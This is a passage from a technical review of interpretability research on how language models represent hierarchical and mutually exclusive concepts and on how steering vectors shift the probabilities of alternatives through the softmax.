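*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post about the first version of the 2025 paper, reports results from running the same code on two other collections of words. One contained emotion words sorted into groups such as joy and sadness, and the other contained five groups of unrelated words, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The joy words appeared to be at right angles to the sadness vector, although one might expect opposites to have a negative cosine similarity. The groups of unrelated words formed a simplex, as the animal categories had.

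Both results are easy to get in a space with many dimensions. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity typically around 0.02 in magnitude. Five random vectors almost always form a simplex, because they fail to only if they all lie in a flat space of three dimensions or fewer. Whitening can also create right angles. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, and its token vectors were linearly independent, whitening would turn them into a regular simplex. Averages of those vectors would then satisfy the parent–child theorem for any invented hierarchy. Gemma-2B has about 125 tokens per dimension, so this isn't guaranteed there, but nearly orthogonal word vectors can have a similar effect.

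Kiho Park, the paper's first author, agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new ones in a second version. One baseline replaced each concept's parent with a random concept. The cosine similarity between the parent and the difference "child minus parent" was close to 0 for real parents but far from 0 for random ones. High dimensions alone would not make this difference perpendicular to the parent, because if the child vector c and the parent vector p are unrelated, equal in length and at right angles to each other, c − p has a cosine similarity of −0.71 with p.

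Shuffling the token vectors among the words was a harder test, and at first the right angles remained. The cause was that every word in the child category is also in the parent category. Suppose the parent has N words, the child has n of them, and the word vectors are all at right angles with squared length L. If p and c are the averages for parent and child, then

c · p = nL / (nN) = L/N and p · p = NL / N² = L/N,

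so (c − p) · p = 0, whatever the words mean. To remove this effect, Park and colleagues chose a separate random 70% of the words for each concept. The cosine similarity then moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 for the real ones.

Park also replied that the plot of joy and sadness did not use an estimated vector for joy. Estimating both vectors from the post's word lists gave a cosine similarity of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference "sadness minus joy". The theory doesn't predict a right angle here, because neither emotion is a parent of the other. The sadness and joy vectors aren't opposites. Their similarity is positive, as one would expect if both contain a shared component for emotion, and about ten times the typical size for random directions.

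Park argued that the evidence for the simplices is in the positions of the words. Each category's words should cluster at that category's corner, although in practice they are somewhat dispersed.

The objection is right that finding a simplex doesn't show that a model treats categories as alternatives, because nonsense categories also form one. The projections of held-out words are better evidence that a category has its own vector, because the result did not hold when the researchers shuffled the vectors.

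The right angle between a parent's vector and "child minus parent" also remains under the controls, but word co-occurrence explains it more simply than a mechanism for hierarchies does. Nava and Wyart built word vectors from their formula for co-occurrence alone and found nearly the same right angles, which disappeared when they shuffled the parents. The result also depends on the choice of inner product. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's token vectors without whitening them, the right angles disappeared.

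Separable concepts may also overlap more than the theory allows. An object can be both beautiful and hard, so these concepts can vary separately. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 contrast vectors, such as "beautiful minus ugly" and "soft minus hard", in middle layers of Llama and Qwen models. Many pairs had substantial cosine similarities, which closely followed the correlations in human ratings of 360 words. Moving a word toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to describe it as soft. The angles don't directly contradict the theorems, because they were measured with the ordinary inner product, but the definition rules out this side effect on the model's answers.

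### Categories in the middle layers

The causal inner product applies to the last layer, and the word lists contain only single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studied the middle layers of four models, using longer names such as "Babe Ruth". Given the text "Osaka is part of", a model has to get from its activation for "Osaka" to the answer "Japan". The researchers approximated this step with a linear map and ran it backwards to obtain a vector for "part of Japan". In Llama 3.1 8B, these vectors identified the right parent for 68% of places and 89% of people, including in branches of the hierarchy not used to fit the map.

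Subtracting the vector for the correct parent and adding the vector for another parent tests whether these vectors affect the model's answer. This made the new answer more likely than the old one in 67% of trials with places, 65% with people and 35% with research topics. For example, soccer became more likely than baseball as Hank Aaron's sport, but basketball remained the more likely answer for LeBron James. The intervention adds the difference between two sibling categories' vectors, and the score compares only those two answers, so other sports could have become more or less likely without changing the score.

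### Eight languages

Languages also form a hierarchy, since they group into families such as Germanic and Romance. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). They used Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. For each of the 28 pairs of languages, they computed a contrast vector by averaging the differences between the token vectors of translated words.

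Contrasts that share a language overlap because of how they are calculated. Even if the vectors for all eight languages were equally long and at right angles to each other, "French minus English" and "Spanish minus English" would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both subtract English. Most contrasts without a common language were nearly at right angles. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in many dimensions can produce this by itself, so they focus on the exceptions, which tended to follow linguistic similarity. For example, the contrast between Italian and Portuguese also partly separated French text from Spanish text. Some overlaps came from spelling. German capitalizes its nouns, and the contrasts involving German overlapped with a capitalization vector.

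Within each family, the four languages formed a shape resembling a tetrahedron, roughly at right angles to the vector for the family. Four groups of random words would probably form a tetrahedron too, so the distances between the corners are more informative than the shape itself. More closely related languages lay nearer each other. The corners are therefore not interchangeable, and a vector toward Spanish could affect Portuguese and French differently. The study covers languages from only two families, all written in the Latin alphabet.

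When the researchers added a contrast vector to the activation, the logits of translated words shifted in the expected direction, and shifted further as the steering strength increased. The effect on generated text was limited and depended heavily on the context and on how the model splits words into tokens. Srivastav's steering toward Chinese, by contrast, changed nearly all the output. The two studies used different languages, layers and strengths, so it is hard to tell why their results differed.

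### Recovering a whole category

Steering toward "animal" should be able to produce many different animals. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, compared ten methods for finding the region of activation space that corresponds to such a concept. Their benchmark, MAxBench, covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years in four models. The researchers sample a point s from the region that a method has found and move the activation h partway toward it:

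h′ = (1 − α)h + αs.

The model then responds to a prompt that does not mention the concept. A second language model judges whether the response expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the prompt. The benchmark also measures how many different members and subcategories appear across the responses. It combines these scores into a total between 0 and 2, and a method that only produces responses about dogs gets a low total.

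The best general-purpose methods used an affine subspace, a central point plus movement in a few directions. A simplex of siblings lies in such a space. If the centre is the average of the siblings, it represents what they share, and the directions represent how they differ. In Gemma-3-1B, the five affine-subspace methods scored 1.54 to 1.59, against 1.04 for a single difference-of-means vector. When Appapogu and colleagues added single vectors in the usual way, the responses often mentioned only a few members of the category.

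In Gemma-3-1B, most of the advantage came from the centre, since random points scattered around it in all directions still scored 1.39. Such points did much worse in the other models, where the directions evidently mattered more. The Gemma-3-1B result fits the idea that siblings share a large component, but the benchmark does not measure how steering toward one sibling affects the others. Asking the model to mention the concept scored only 0.98 in Gemma-3-1B but generally beat the steering methods in the larger models.

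Days of the week have an order, so the researchers also tried a closed curve through the average activations of the seven days. In Gemma-3-27B, the curve scored 1.93, compared with 1.87 for prompting and 1.76 to 1.84 for the affine methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 1.71, slightly below all the affine methods, even though other experiments had found the days arranged in a circle in a model of the same family.

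## Components inside the network that suppress a rival concept

An image generator given the prompt "a dog" draws a dog and no cat. Its cat features may be inactive because nothing in the prompt activates them, or because a component that responds to "dog" suppresses them. An experimenter has to find such a component and change it to tell these explanations apart.

### A feature that suppresses cats

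Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, looked for such components in FLUX.1 schnell, a model that turns random noise into an image in four steps. They trained transcoders, networks that reproduce the computation of one part of a layer using a small number of active features. The transcoders let them calculate how much each earlier feature raises or lowers a later one. They found that a feature active on the word "dog" in the prompt has a negative connection to a feature for cats in the image.

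To test this suppressor, the researchers multiplied the activations of chosen features by negative numbers, which reverses and amplifies their effect. They used 12 scenes, each with a dog prompt and a cat prompt, and three random starting points per prompt. Annotators labelled the images without knowing which condition produced them. Each row of the table covers 36 images.

| Prompt | Features changed, with multiplier | Result |
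|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features, −60 | Cat gone in 88.9% |
| Dog | Suppressor, −60 | Cat appears in 0% |
| Dog | Dog features, −60 | Dog gone in 80.6%, cat appears in 2.8% |
| Dog | Dog features, −20, and suppressor, −30 | Dog becomes a cat in 36.1% |

Switching the animal from a dog to a cat required changing both the dog features and the suppressor. Reversing only the suppressor had no effect because the dog features still determined which animal appeared. Reversing only the dog features usually removed the dog, but the suppressor was still active, and a cat almost never took its place.

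Mazur and colleagues note that the last test also used different strengths from the others, so it doesn't isolate the suppressor. In addition, a multiplier of −30 doesn't just switch the suppressor off; it replaces a push against cats with a push toward them that is 30 times as strong. The experiment therefore shows that this connection can influence the image, but not whether the suppressor's normal activity keeps cats out. A multiplier of 0 would test that more directly. The researchers also found this example in an exploratory search through about 2,000 features, so it provides little evidence of how common suppressors are.

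The same model draws a flying animal for the ambiguous prompt "a bat", although features for baseball are also active. The researchers could change the reading without suppressing anything, by amplifying five features that respond to words such as "batter" and "glove". The baseball reading appeared in 33% of 30 images at a multiplier of 30 and in 70% at 100. In the example shown, the lower multiplier produced a baseball bat alongside the animal. A picture can show both senses of "bat", even though they exclude each other as readings of the word.

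On prompts such as "a baseball bat on a table", reversing the features that respond to the words "baseball bat" replaced or removed the object in 22 of 48 images, often leaving a related object such as a ball. Reversing the context features mostly kept the shape but turned the bat into a plain wooden stick.

For the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table", amplifying blue had no visible effect, and suppressing red mostly gave a green apple. Doing both gave a blue apple in three of five images. A concept that the prompt names may be harder to displace than one the model produces by default, such as the flying bat, but five images are too few to be sure.

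In language models, too, removing one answer does not always produce another. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports attempts in four domains to replace a model's answer with a chosen alternative by intervening on selected features. In 36–66% of pairs, depending on the domain, the original answer disappeared but the alternative did not appear. Intervening on random features from the same layers also often removed the original answer, and in three of the four domains the removal rate was within 25 percentage points of the rate for the selected features. An answer's disappearance is therefore weak evidence that an intervention acted on a mechanism specific to that answer.

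### Neurons for "true" and "false"

A neuron in a language model adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how active the neuron is. As with a steering vector, this vector's inner products with the token vectors show which tokens it directly raises and lowers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists these tokens for neurons and other components related to truth in four open models. The table shows five of the neurons.

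| Model | Tokens raised most | Tokens lowered most |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "true", "yes" | "false" |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "false" | "true" |
| Mistral-7B | "true" | "zero" |
| Llama-3-8B | "truth" | "oby", "imore", "tell" |
| Llama-3-8B | "iller", "rello" | "lie", "lies" |

The first two neurons promote one verdict and suppress the other, but many others have an unrelated word or a meaningless fragment at one end. Only 14 of the 35 components listed for Mistral have words for truth at one end and words for falsity at the other. Increasing the activity of the neuron for "truth" in the table would not specifically suppress "lie", which would lose probability mainly through the softmax. A neuron's activity can also be negative in these models, which swaps the two columns.

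The lists come from the weights alone, so they don't show how much each neuron affects an answer. To measure that, Ahmad and colleagues gave the models pairs of statements that differ in one fact and asked whether each statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons had a large effect on the verdict, including the first neuron in the table. Replacing these neurons' activity with their activity on the other statement in the pair cut the logit gap between the right and wrong verdicts by 53–57%.

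Removing a component often changes the output less than its contribution suggests. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, removed the components that contributed most to a predicted token in a small model with the GPT-2 architecture. The token's logit fell by only 42–50% of the sum of their contributions. Researchers call this self-repair because other components appear to compensate for the loss.

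Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Some later components oppose the verdict even when the model is intact, in proportion to the strength of the core neurons' signal. When that signal weakens, so does the opposition. They describe the contribution E of a later component to the correct verdict as

E(λ) = c + γλ,

where c and γ are constants for that component and class of statement. The dose λ is 1 when the core neurons have their normal activity, 0 when they are midway between their values for the true and false statements, and −1 when they have the value for the opposite statement. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight.

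One Qwen neuron contributes −2.86 to the logit gap on true statements at λ = 1, and −0.50 at λ = −1. A line through these points has slope γ = −1.18 and intercept c = −1.68. Removing the core's signal (λ = 0) would therefore change the neuron's contribution from −2.86 to −1.68. The neuron would still push the output away from the correct answer, only less strongly, so the 1.18-logit increase could be mistaken for a repair.

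Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers selected components with words for truth or falsity at one end, so the proportion may differ elsewhere in the network. They also studied only one task, and only at the position where the model outputs its verdict.

A counterweight works against whichever verdict is leading, whereas the dog feature helps the leading option by lowering its rival. A counterweight should therefore make it harder to steer from one verdict to the other. At λ = −3, when Qwen's verdict had already switched, the neuron in the example contributed +2.93 to the original answer.

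### Small pushes and sudden switches

These counterweights respond almost linearly to the dose between λ = 1 and λ = −1, but the output of a whole network can change abruptly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually moved the activation after the first layer from its value for one prompt to its value for another. The output hardly changed while the activation stayed within a "stable region", then changed sharply at the region's boundary. The path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary. Untrained networks had no stable regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

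Researchers call the flat part of this response an activation plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) suggest in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* that plateaus come from a form of error correction. In superposition, later layers need to remove interference between concepts without removing real signals, as the negative biases in the toy autoencoders did on a small scale.

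If this is right, a network should respond more to a push along one concept's direction than to an equally large push split between two concepts. The researchers rotated the activation in layer 2 toward various directions, keeping its length fixed, and found the angle at which the second-to-last layer had changed by a set amount. They summarized the results with an exponent p. If two directions at right angles each reach the threshold at angle θ, an equal mixture of them reaches it at an angle θ′ given by

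sin θ′ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) sin θ.

With p = 2, the mixture needs the same angle as either direction alone, and with a larger p it needs a larger angle. In six models, p was about 2.3 for contrast vectors such as "he" minus "she" and about 2 for random directions. At 2.3, the sine of the angle is about 5% larger for the mixture, so the preference for concept directions is consistent but small. The analysis left out pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.1, including many pairs of languages, so it provides little evidence about closely related siblings. Plateaus could also have another cause, such as a general robustness to noise learned in training.

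Whatever causes them, plateaus affect how strong a steering vector must be to replace one alternative with another. A weak vector might barely change the output, and a slightly stronger one might switch it completely. Extrapolating from weak vectors would then underestimate the effect of stronger ones. The threshold should also depend on where the activation starts. If the region for English is larger than the region for Greek, as one of the studies described earlier found, leaving English may take a stronger vector.

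Averages over many prompts can hide such thresholds. Suppose three prompts switch from English to French at steering strengths of 2, 4 and 6. The share of French answers rises from 0 to a third, two thirds and then 1, which looks gradual even though each prompt switches suddenly. Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the steered layer from the measured one, so steering an early layer should produce clearer thresholds than steering a late one.

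Within a plateau, small pushes in random directions also have little effect, even when they favour no alternative concept. A threshold alone is therefore not evidence that one concept suppresses another.

### Evidence that models mostly promote the winner

Oskin looked directly for components that suppress a losing token. He collected pairs of passages that end in the same four tokens but lead the model to confidently predict different next tokens, so the token that wins in one passage is a plausible loser in the other. If models chose between such tokens by suppression, the contributions of the loser's components should add up to a negative total. The total was positive in at least 95% of pairs, and the winner's total was larger by a median of three to five logits.

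Removing eight components that promoted the winner changed the prediction in 30–72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing the eight that most opposed the loser made it win in only 8–26% of pairs, and Oskin found that the same procedure would help any other token about as much. Models contain a great deal of opposition to every token, but it is spread thinly over thousands of components and isn't specific to a particular rival. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour.

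Suppression is more likely to appear in negation, because a phrase like "not a gas" explicitly rules out an option. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B might handle such phrases. The models could suppress words related to "gas", or they could build a representation of "not a gas" that promotes words such as "solid". The paper examined the ten tokens that the middle attention layers promoted most and the ten they suppressed most. In more than 80% of examples, at least one promoted token fit the negated phrase, while in just over 30%, at least one suppressed token was related to the excluded concept.

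Both figures come from a lenient test, since a single matching token in any of nine layers was enough to count. The test may have been more lenient for the first figure, because many more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia". Still, Zhou and colleagues found both mechanisms, so some suppression probably occurs. Neither mechanism was reliable, since six models chose the right answer to negated prompts only 45–58% of the time. Later attention layers often promoted the excluded option, such as "frog" when the prompt asked for an animal that is not an amphibian.

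*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared promotion with suppression on three sets of reasoning questions, using LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Its promotion method rescales the activation entries that best distinguish correct from incorrect answers, up to 100 of them. Its suppression method shrinks the entries that distinguish them least. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

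| Method | BoolQ (yes or no) | COPA (causes and effects) | WinoGrande (pronouns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 70.5 | 70.8 | 50.9 |
| Suppression | 73.4 | 71.6 | 53.1 |
| Promotion | 75.6 | 82.8 | 53.3 |

Promotion did better on all three, but the difference on WinoGrande amounts to about two of 1,267 questions. The comparison also doesn't test the suppression of a rival, because shrinking uninformative entries reduces noise and does not specifically target the wrong answer. The promotion method reverses the sign of any selected entry that is usually higher for incorrect answers, so some of its gain may come from acting against the rival. The results support steering the entries that matter to the choice, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Feng and colleagues draw in favour of promotion.

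Networks can learn to depend heavily on inhibition when their design encourages it. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) describes models that represent each word by several sense vectors and can give a sense a negative weight. After training, about 45% of the total weight was negative. Removing the negative weights from a model with 70 million parameters raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 23.5 to 350. However, a model trained without negative weights from the start was only about one point worse than the original. The original model used inhibition as a general part of combining words, not specifically to choose between the senses of ambiguous words such as "bank".

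## How a steering vector changes the probability of every alternative

Steering toward one option can make the alternatives less likely even in a network without suppressors, because the softmax makes all the probabilities sum to one. When the experimenter adds the vector in the last layer, a short formula gives the effect on every alternative. The formula is exact if the experimenter adds the vector after the final normalization, which rescales the activation just before the model computes the logits.

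### The last-layer rule

Let g_k be the output vector of alternative k, so that its logit is h · g_k when the final activation is h. Adding αv changes this logit to

(h + αv) · g_k = h · g_k + α s_k, where s_k = v · g_k.

The number s_k is the alternative's shift, the change in its logit per unit of steering strength. Because the softmax takes the exponential of each logit, steering multiplies the weight of alternative k by exp(α s_k). Dividing by the new total turns the weights back into probabilities:

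p′(k) = p(k) exp(α s_k) / Σ p(j) exp(α s_j), with the sum over all alternatives j.

The ratio of two alternatives' probabilities depends only on their own shifts. It changes by a factor of exp(α(s_i − s_j)). The probability of a single alternative depends on the shifts of all the others as well. Its rate of change is

dp(k)/dα = p(k) (s_k − s̄), where s̄ = Σ p(j) s_j.

Here s̄ is the average shift, weighted by the current probabilities. A small positive push therefore lowers an alternative's probability only if its shift is below this average. An alternative with a positive shift can still lose probability if others have larger shifts.

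*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how these probabilities change as the steering strength α increases. The average shift rises at a rate equal to the variance of the shifts, because steering keeps moving probability toward the outputs with the largest shifts. An alternative with an intermediate shift gains probability until the average overtakes its shift, and then loses probability, a pattern the paper calls a bump. The only exceptions are the alternatives with the highest shift, which keep gaining, and those with the lowest, which lose probability throughout.

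### Bird, mammal and fish

Suppose a model may next mention a bird, a mammal, a fish or something else. Each animal class k has the output vector v_k = a + d_k, where a is the shared "animal" component and d_k distinguishes the class from the other two. Let a have length 1 and be orthogonal to every d_k. The three d_k also have length 1, and each pair has an inner product of −1/2, so they form the equilateral triangle described earlier for three exclusive features.

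The inner product of the bird vector with itself is 1 + 1 = 2, and with either sibling it is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so the cosine similarity between siblings is 0.25. Adding α times the bird vector raises the logit of "bird" by 2α and the logits of "mammal" and "fish" by α/2. We assume that the logit of everything else doesn't change and that each class starts with a probability of 0.1.

| Vector added | α | Bird | Mammal | Fish | Everything else |
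|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| Bird | 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.570 |
| Bird | 1 | 0.418 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.396 |
| Bird | 2 | 0.814 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.104 |
| Bird | −1 | 0.016 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.838 |
| Bird minus mammal | 1 | 0.353 | 0.018 | 0.079 | 0.551 |

Before steering, the average shift is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. Mammals and fish each have a shift of 0.5, which is above this average, so a small push toward "bird" also makes them more likely. The probability of each peaks at about α = 0.42, returns to 0.1 at about α = 0.8, and then keeps falling. Steering toward birds therefore slightly promotes mammals at α = 0.5 but suppresses them at α = 2, and an experimenter who tried only one of these values would miss the reversal.

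The effect also depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose the prompt is already about animals, so that each class starts at 0.3 and everything else at 0.1. The average shift is 0.9, and the siblings lose probability as soon as steering begins. At α = 0.5, each has fallen to 0.228. The same vector at the same strength can therefore make mammals more likely after one prompt and less likely after another.

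### Why a falling probability is not inhibition

At α = 1, the probability of "mammal" has fallen from 0.1 to 0.093, although its logit has risen by 0.5. Its ratio to everything else except the steered concept has risen from 0.14 to 0.24. If a component had suppressed "mammal" specifically, this ratio would have fallen.

Comparing a sibling's probability with those of unrelated outputs is therefore a better test for inhibition than looking at the sibling's probability alone. Only differences between logits affect the output, but unrelated words can serve as a reference if the steering vector has little effect on them. In the ideal geometry that Park and colleagues derived for categories, the ratio of the probability of mammal words to that of unrelated words would stay the same.

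Many experiments instead report the gap between two logits. Braun, for example, uses the logit of the answer that matches a behaviour minus the logit of the answer that doesn't. Competition from other outputs doesn't affect this measure, but it can't show whether steering promoted one answer or suppressed the other. In the example, adding the bird vector once raises the logit of "bird" by 2 and that of "mammal" by 0.5, which widens the gap by 1.5. Adding only its distinguishing part, d_bird, widens the gap by the same amount, but it does so by raising "bird" by 1 and lowering "mammal" by 0.5.

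Counting words in generated text can miss changes of either kind. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept's probability may vary while staying too low for it to appear often in samples. If steering raised a sibling concept's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a few dozen generated replies would probably not reveal the increase.

### Subtracting a vector

Subtracting the bird vector at α = −1 reduces the probability of birds to nearly zero. It also makes mammals and fish less likely, because it removes some of the shared "animal" component. Most of the freed probability therefore goes to everything else, which rises from 0.70 to 0.84.

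If the prompt is already about animals, with each class at 0.3, the same subtraction raises mammals and fish to 0.36 each and doubles everything else from 0.1 to 0.2. In both cases, mammals and fish have the same shift, so the ratio between them doesn't change. If the prompt had made mammals ten times as likely as fish, they would still be ten times as likely after the subtraction.

An experimenter who wants a particular replacement therefore has to include it in the vector, for example by subtracting "bird minus mammal" instead of "bird".

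### The contrast decides who loses

The contrast vector "bird minus mammal" equals d_bird − d_mammal. It raises the logit of "bird" by 1.5, lowers that of "mammal" by 1.5 and leaves that of "fish" unchanged. The probability of "fish" still falls from 0.1 to 0.079, but only because the sum of the exponentiated logits has grown. The probabilities of all other alternatives with unchanged logits fall in the same proportion.

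For a difference-of-means vector in the last layer, a token's shift is its average log probability in the positive texts minus its average log probability in the negative texts, apart from a constant that is the same for every token. Suppose the positive texts are about birds, and mammal words have a probability of 2% in them, 1% in text in general and 30% in texts about mammals. If the negative set is text in general, the shift for mammal words is ln(0.02/0.01) = +0.7, so the bird vector also promotes mammal words. If the negative set is texts about mammals, the same positive texts give a shift of ln(0.02/0.30) = −2.7.

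Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a stricter version for an idealized model, in which each token has one probability in contexts about its concept and a lower one in all other contexts. If a token is 20 times as likely in contexts about its concept, steering toward that concept shifts it by ln 20 ≈ 3. Tokens for any other concept shift by −3 times the fraction of negative texts about that concept. Mammal tokens therefore shift by −3 and fish tokens by 0 when all the negative texts are about mammals, and both shift by −1.5 when half the texts are about mammals and half about fish.

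In this model, mammal words are no more likely in texts about birds than in texts about tax law, so no sibling has a positive shift. Real siblings share contexts, which is why the probability of mammals rose at first in the example above, but the model leaves this out.

An alternative with a shift of zero can still gain probability when a contrast vector of moderate strength moves the model from one alternative towards another. Suppose the model is about to mention a mammal with probability 0.8, a bird or a fish with 0.05 each, and something else with 0.1. Adding "bird minus mammal" once raises fish from 0.05 to 0.09, because the weight of "mammal" falls by more than the weight of "bird" rises. Adding it twice instead lowers fish to 0.04 and raises bird to 0.84.

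Park and colleagues saw something similar in their study of softmax geometry, using MetaCLIP-2, a model that scores how well images match a text. When they steered from "a photo of one cat" toward "dog", the top-ranked image partway through showed both a cat and a dog. The match with "cat" still raises such an image's score, and steering toward "dog" lowers that score less than it lowers the scores of images showing only cats.

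They also moved the activation in a straight line from one text's activation to another's. In the last layer, an output's weight at the halfway point is the geometric mean of its two original probabilities. Suppose the text "a black dog" gives an image of a black dog a probability of 0.5, the text "a white dog" gives it 0.01, and both texts give an image of a black-and-white dog 0.1. Halfway, the weights of the two images are √(0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.07 and 0.1, so the image of the black-and-white dog becomes more likely than that of the black dog. The experiment produced this pattern with real images. With two texts that led a language model to predict "Paris" and "Berlin", the midpoint favoured words that fit both texts, such as "the" and "called".

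### Tests of the bump

To look for bumps in real networks, Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven language models, with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters, toward 12 concepts such as joy, evil and coding. For each, they plotted the probabilities of the eight tokens most likely under very strong steering. Most of these probabilities rose and then fell, while a few rose throughout. The pattern appeared even when they steered early or middle layers, where the last-layer formula isn't exact.

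The researchers chose these tokens because they dominate under strong steering, and nearly all were words for the target concept. The plots are therefore good evidence of competition among words for "evil", but little direct evidence about siblings. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the share of replies that another model judged evil rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came mostly from replies with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted, and a stricter definition removed most of it. This error is more informative than the plots because it shows related words peaking before the target takes over, as the rule predicts for alternatives with intermediate shifts.

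The theory also predicts that the target concept's total probability keeps rising with α, in an S-shaped curve. The paper says that other concepts with only intermediate shifts return to their unsteered probability under strong steering, but by its formula their probability goes to zero, as in the bird example.

### Steering as a change in prior odds

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* arrives at a similar equation from Bayesian statistics. In Bayes' rule, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are its prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. On a logarithmic scale, the two add up. The paper treats a concept as a hypothesis about how the model should respond. Examples in the prompt provide evidence for it, and steering changes its prior odds. The log-odds of concept c against its complement, "anything but c", are then

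log [p(c) / (1 − p(c))] = b + sα + γN^(1−β).

Here b is the log-odds without steering or examples, s is the effect of one unit of steering, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants γ and β determine how much the examples count and how quickly the value of each additional example declines.

Suppose a model adopts a persona 1% of the time, which is a log-odds of −4.6. If steering adds 4.6 to the log-odds, the probability becomes 50%, and if it adds 9.2, the probability becomes 99%. A shift of a given size changes the probability much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. If examples in the prompt have already added 2.3, steering needs to add only another 2.3 to reach 50%. The equation therefore predicts that when the probability is near 50%, a few more examples or slightly stronger steering can abruptly change the model's behaviour.

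The researchers tested this with five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. They asked each model whether it would say a given statement, after up to 128 earlier questions answered in character. The answer that matched the persona was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a general bias toward "yes" could not explain the results. For each persona and model, they fitted the four constants to averages over 100 prompts, then predicted the probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

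Correlations this high are easier to reach when many of the probabilities are close to 1, and most of the omitted strengths lay between strengths the researchers had used. Predicting how many examples are needed to make the persona the more likely option is a harder test. The correlations on that test were 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

The equation worked only over a limited range of steering strengths. Beyond about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others, Llama's answers drifted toward an even split between "yes" and "no". Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini. Because the equation was fit to averages, individual prompts could still have switched suddenly, each at a different strength.

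### From two alternatives to many

If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the last-layer rule and the log-odds equation agree, and the constant s is the shift of one answer minus the shift of the other. With more than two possible answers, the complement of an answer is a mixture of all the others. Steering changes the proportions of that mixture, so s is not quite constant.

The difference can be hard to notice. In the first bird example, the log-odds of "bird" against everything that isn't a bird rise by 1.87 between α = 0 and α = 1, and by 1.81 between α = 1 and α = 2, so a straight line would fit them almost perfectly. Over the same range, the probability of "mammal" rises and then falls by more than half. A close fit for the steered concept therefore doesn't determine how the probabilities of its siblings change.

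One test in the paper had three possible answers. The models had to label financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but with the labels swapped around, and the researchers steered between the normal and the swapped scheme. The correlation was 0.96, but they measured only the probability of the swapped label, so the test again compared one option with all the others combined.

A straightforward extension gives each alternative its own prior, evidence and shift, and lets the softmax divide the total:

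p(k) ∝ prior(k) × evidence(k) × exp(α s_k).

This is the last-layer rule with the original probability split into two factors. For K alternatives it needs K − 1 separate shifts, since adding the same constant to every alternative's shift has no effect on the probabilities. A researcher who measures only one alternative against its complement can't recover these shifts.

Separate log-odds equations for each concept would not work for exclusive alternatives, because their probabilities cannot total more than 1. The paper's derivation assumes that the directions of different concepts are nearly perpendicular, so steering toward one leaves the others unchanged. If steering raised the probability of birds from 0.1 to 0.95 while mammals and fish stayed at 0.1 each, the total would be 1.15. The assumption of nearly perpendicular directions is also least safe for sibling concepts like these.

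Emotions can occur together, so separate equations make more sense for them. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rated each one after every sentence for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. Each rating, from 0 to 10, answered a separate question, so a higher score for one emotion did not have to lower another. Steering toward sadness still raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Competition in a softmax can't explain the drop in happiness, which suggests that the sadness vector itself points partly away from happiness.

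Bigelow and colleagues also mapped the emotions using the unsteered model's ratings of stories. The map resembled one from psychology that arranges emotions by how pleasant and intense they are. Emotions close together on the map tended to move together under steering, with a correlation of 0.65. For six story genres, the correlation was 0.42. Distance on the map is a useful but rough guide to the separate shifts that the softmax version needs.

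### Steering before the last layer

Most experimenters add the vector in an earlier layer, where the shift v · g_k is no longer enough to predict the outcome. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the resulting logits as

logit(k) = normalize(h + αv + R(α)) · g_k,

where h is the unsteered activation at the steered layer and R(α) is everything that later layers add, including their response to the steering. The last-layer rule leaves out both the normalization and R(α).

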